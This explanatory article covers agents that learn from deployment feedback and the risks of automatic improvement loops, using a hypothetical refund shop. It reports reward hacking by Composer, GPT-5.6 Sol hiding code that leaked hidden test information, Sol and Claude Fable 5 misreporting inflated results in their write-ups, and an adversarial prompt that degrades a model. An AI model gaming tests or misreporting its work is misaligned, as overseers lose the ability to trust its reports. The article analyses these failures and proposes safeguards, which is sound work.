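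The measured gains were modest. In a comparison between groups of users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often, users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor had earlier used the method on Tab, which suggests code as the user types. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but had fewer to ignore.

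Few companies have that much data. At 10,000 tokens per refund, the shop would produce 100 million tokens a month, while Cursor uses billions in each cycle. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how a small model could learn from less. A user usually judges one result and moves on, so the feedback may show that the result was bad but not what a better one would be. The method saves a copy of the files as they were before the task. When idle, the agent retries the task in that copy, scores its attempts in light of the user's feedback, and trains on them.

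This improved the later work of two small open models more than the rival methods tested did. A shop could rerun refunds in a copy of its database in the same way, without sending anyone money. But the feedback in these experiments came from simulated users with detailed grading rules, and an agent that scores itself wrongly would train on its own mistakes.

### Why the success signal matters

All four methods rely on some way to tell good results from bad ones. Many runs are of little use if nobody knows which ones went well, as with the refunds that went to strangers. This limits what agents can learn from real-world use, which *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls a "virtually unlimited" source of learning signal.

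ACE can depend heavily on having correct answers to learn from. In one test, the agent labeled items in financial reports as they arrived. When the correct answer was available after each item, ACE raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7%. Without the answers, accuracy fell to 67.3%, below the 70.7% the agent scored with no playbook. Results on a second financial test improved even without the answers.

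Programming suits these methods because tests can run within minutes, but software can pass its tests without working properly. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. An automatic loop that rewarded the model's test scores would have reinforced this cheating.

An insurer may have to wait months for a claim to show whether an agent's decision was sound. If the agent handles 10,000 cases a month and a harmful change takes six months to show up, the change will have affected 60,000 cases. By then the loop may have made many other changes, making it hard to tell which one caused the losses. A quicker measure, such as whether a supervisor approved the decision, avoids the delay but trains the agent to win approval rather than to make sound decisions.

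Customer ratings have the same weakness. Suppose 1,500 of the shop's 10,000 monthly requests fall outside its refund policy. Customers who get their $40 back give an average of 4.6 stars, and those who don't get it back give an average of 2.0.

| What the agent does with invalid requests | Average rating | Wrong refunds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses all of them | 4.2 | 0 | $0 |
| Pays half of them | 4.4 | 750 | $30,000 |
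| Pays all of them | 4.6 | 1,500 | $60,000 |

A loop that optimizes ratings could abandon the shop's return policy through a series of small, reasonable-looking edits. It might first add "make an exception if the customer is upset about a late return", then extend this to customers who have lost the receipt. The loop would keep each edit because it raises the rating, and would reject any edit that restored the policy because it would lower the rating. This could happen without the agent intending to cheat the shop.

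Cursor's staff had to fix two problems of this kind. At first, their training discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by making an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less and less, and they changed the reward. They argue that live users are harder to fool than a simulated test. That is plausible when users want working code, but a customer whose invalid claim is paid has little reason to report the error.

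The shop could have employees check a random sample of refunds against the policy, and it could reject any edit that increases wrong payments, even if the edit raises ratings. The shop could then use ratings to help choose between two versions that are equally correct.

### Overfitting, forgetting and auditing

A loop that tries many changes will eventually find one that looks good by luck. Suppose the shop's agent gets 95% of requests right, and the loop tests 20 edits that make no difference. Each edit has about a 5% chance of passing all 60 test cases (0.95⁶⁰), so if the results are independent, there is a 61% chance that at least one of the 20 will pass them all. The shop would then install a useless edit and believe it had solved the problem.

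The standard safeguard is a separate set of cases that the loop never uses. Agrawal and colleagues caught a failure this way. A variant of GEPA that merges prompts chose the version of the prompt that scored highest on its validation tasks for following instructions. On the unseen test, that version scored 28.2%, compared with 36.9% for the original prompt. But separate sets take more human work. If the shop wants 430 cases for choosing edits and another 430 for the final check, at 15 minutes each, employees will need 215 hours to prepare them.

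Repairs can also damage abilities the agent already had. In a telecom customer-service test, HarnessX added a reminder to the agent's instructions in each of five consecutive rounds. The agent's score rose from 89.5% to 100%, then fell to 94.7% as the new rules began to conflict with older ones. The Critic detected that all five edits were of the same type but still approved a sixth, and the score fell to 80.7%. Two rounds later, the system replaced the accumulated reminders and the score recovered.

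Rerunning old cases catches such damage only if the test measures how often the agent succeeds. The shop could run each important case ten times and reject an edit if the success rate drops. It also helps to use separate harnesses for different kinds of request and to replay old examples when the weights change. These safeguards all add to the cost of every edit.

A system may change before auditors finish examining it. At one release every five hours, Composer could have 144 versions in a month. If a customer disputes a refund from three weeks ago, the shop has to know which version made the decision and be able to run it again. HarnessX attaches an explanation to each accepted edit, records how to undo it, and archives rejected edits. It can also hold risky edits for human approval, but the researchers did not use that feature in their experiments.

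A reviewer who only reads the edits could easily approve a harmful one, as another GEPA experiment shows. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score so that the method searched for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. It found one that cut accuracy from 76% to 10% by adding a few harmless-looking facts, such as that honey never spoils. With this prompt, the model ended most of its replies with the placeholder from the instructions instead of an answer.

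It also makes sense to limit what the loop may change. The components HarnessX edits include the rules that stop an agent from overspending. A shop should keep its refund cap, its test cases and the code that accepts edits where the loop can't alter them.

### A harder kind of redesign

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in October 2026, describes a test of whether AI agents could invent a new method for training language models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips, with no internet access, to improve on a strong existing method. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither agent had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

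Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which is the same mistake as testing 20 useless edits on the shop's 60 cases. Fable 5 wrote in its log that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention them in its write-up at all. A manager who relied on such write-ups would approve useless changes.

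Repairing a harness is easier than finding a better training method. The repair starts from a failure with a record of every step, the fix is often a single rule or check, and a test shows within minutes whether it worked. Someone looking for a better training method has no failed step to correct. Each idea needs an expensive experiment, and the gain may be no larger than the random difference between two runs.

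Coming up with the idea wasn't the only obstacle. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human method in training, and they still didn't match it. Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding the method without crediting it. Models do better with established techniques. The Decoder reports that Sol, given only loose instructions, carried out the later stages of training for Luna, a smaller OpenAI model.

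Epoch AI's test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better than those of a year ago. Its low scores don't mean that models can't maintain a refund agent, since few shops will ever need a new training method. The inflated write-ups matter more to shops, because an automatic repair system has to report accurately whether its repairs worked.

### Automatic improvement in real products

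No company seems to have published a case in which automatic improvement replaced the people who maintain an agent. Cursor comes closest, since software handles much of its routine cycle of collecting data, training and testing. But its staff still had to design the rewards, watch for unexpected behavior and repair the two faults that Composer exploited. Cursor reports how users responded, but not how many hours this work took or whether the new cycle saved any.

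Studies of other products don't supply the missing evidence. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chat models that a company repeatedly trained on live traffic. The developers switched training methods because the new one produced more engagement in user tests. But these models aren't agents with access to payments, and a user who keeps chatting isn't necessarily better off. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that companies usually confine this kind of learning to one narrow part of a system and leave the rest unchanged, and that many papers described as "real-world" report only simulations or tests on past data.

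TechTalks predicts that developers will spend less time patching individual prompts and more time building logs, test sets and acceptance checks. That fits the experiments so far, in which software wrote the repairs but people decided what counted as success. At the shop, an automatic system might have found the fix for mistyped order numbers in an afternoon, but an employee would still have had to read the 48 suspicious refunds to establish that 41 were correct.
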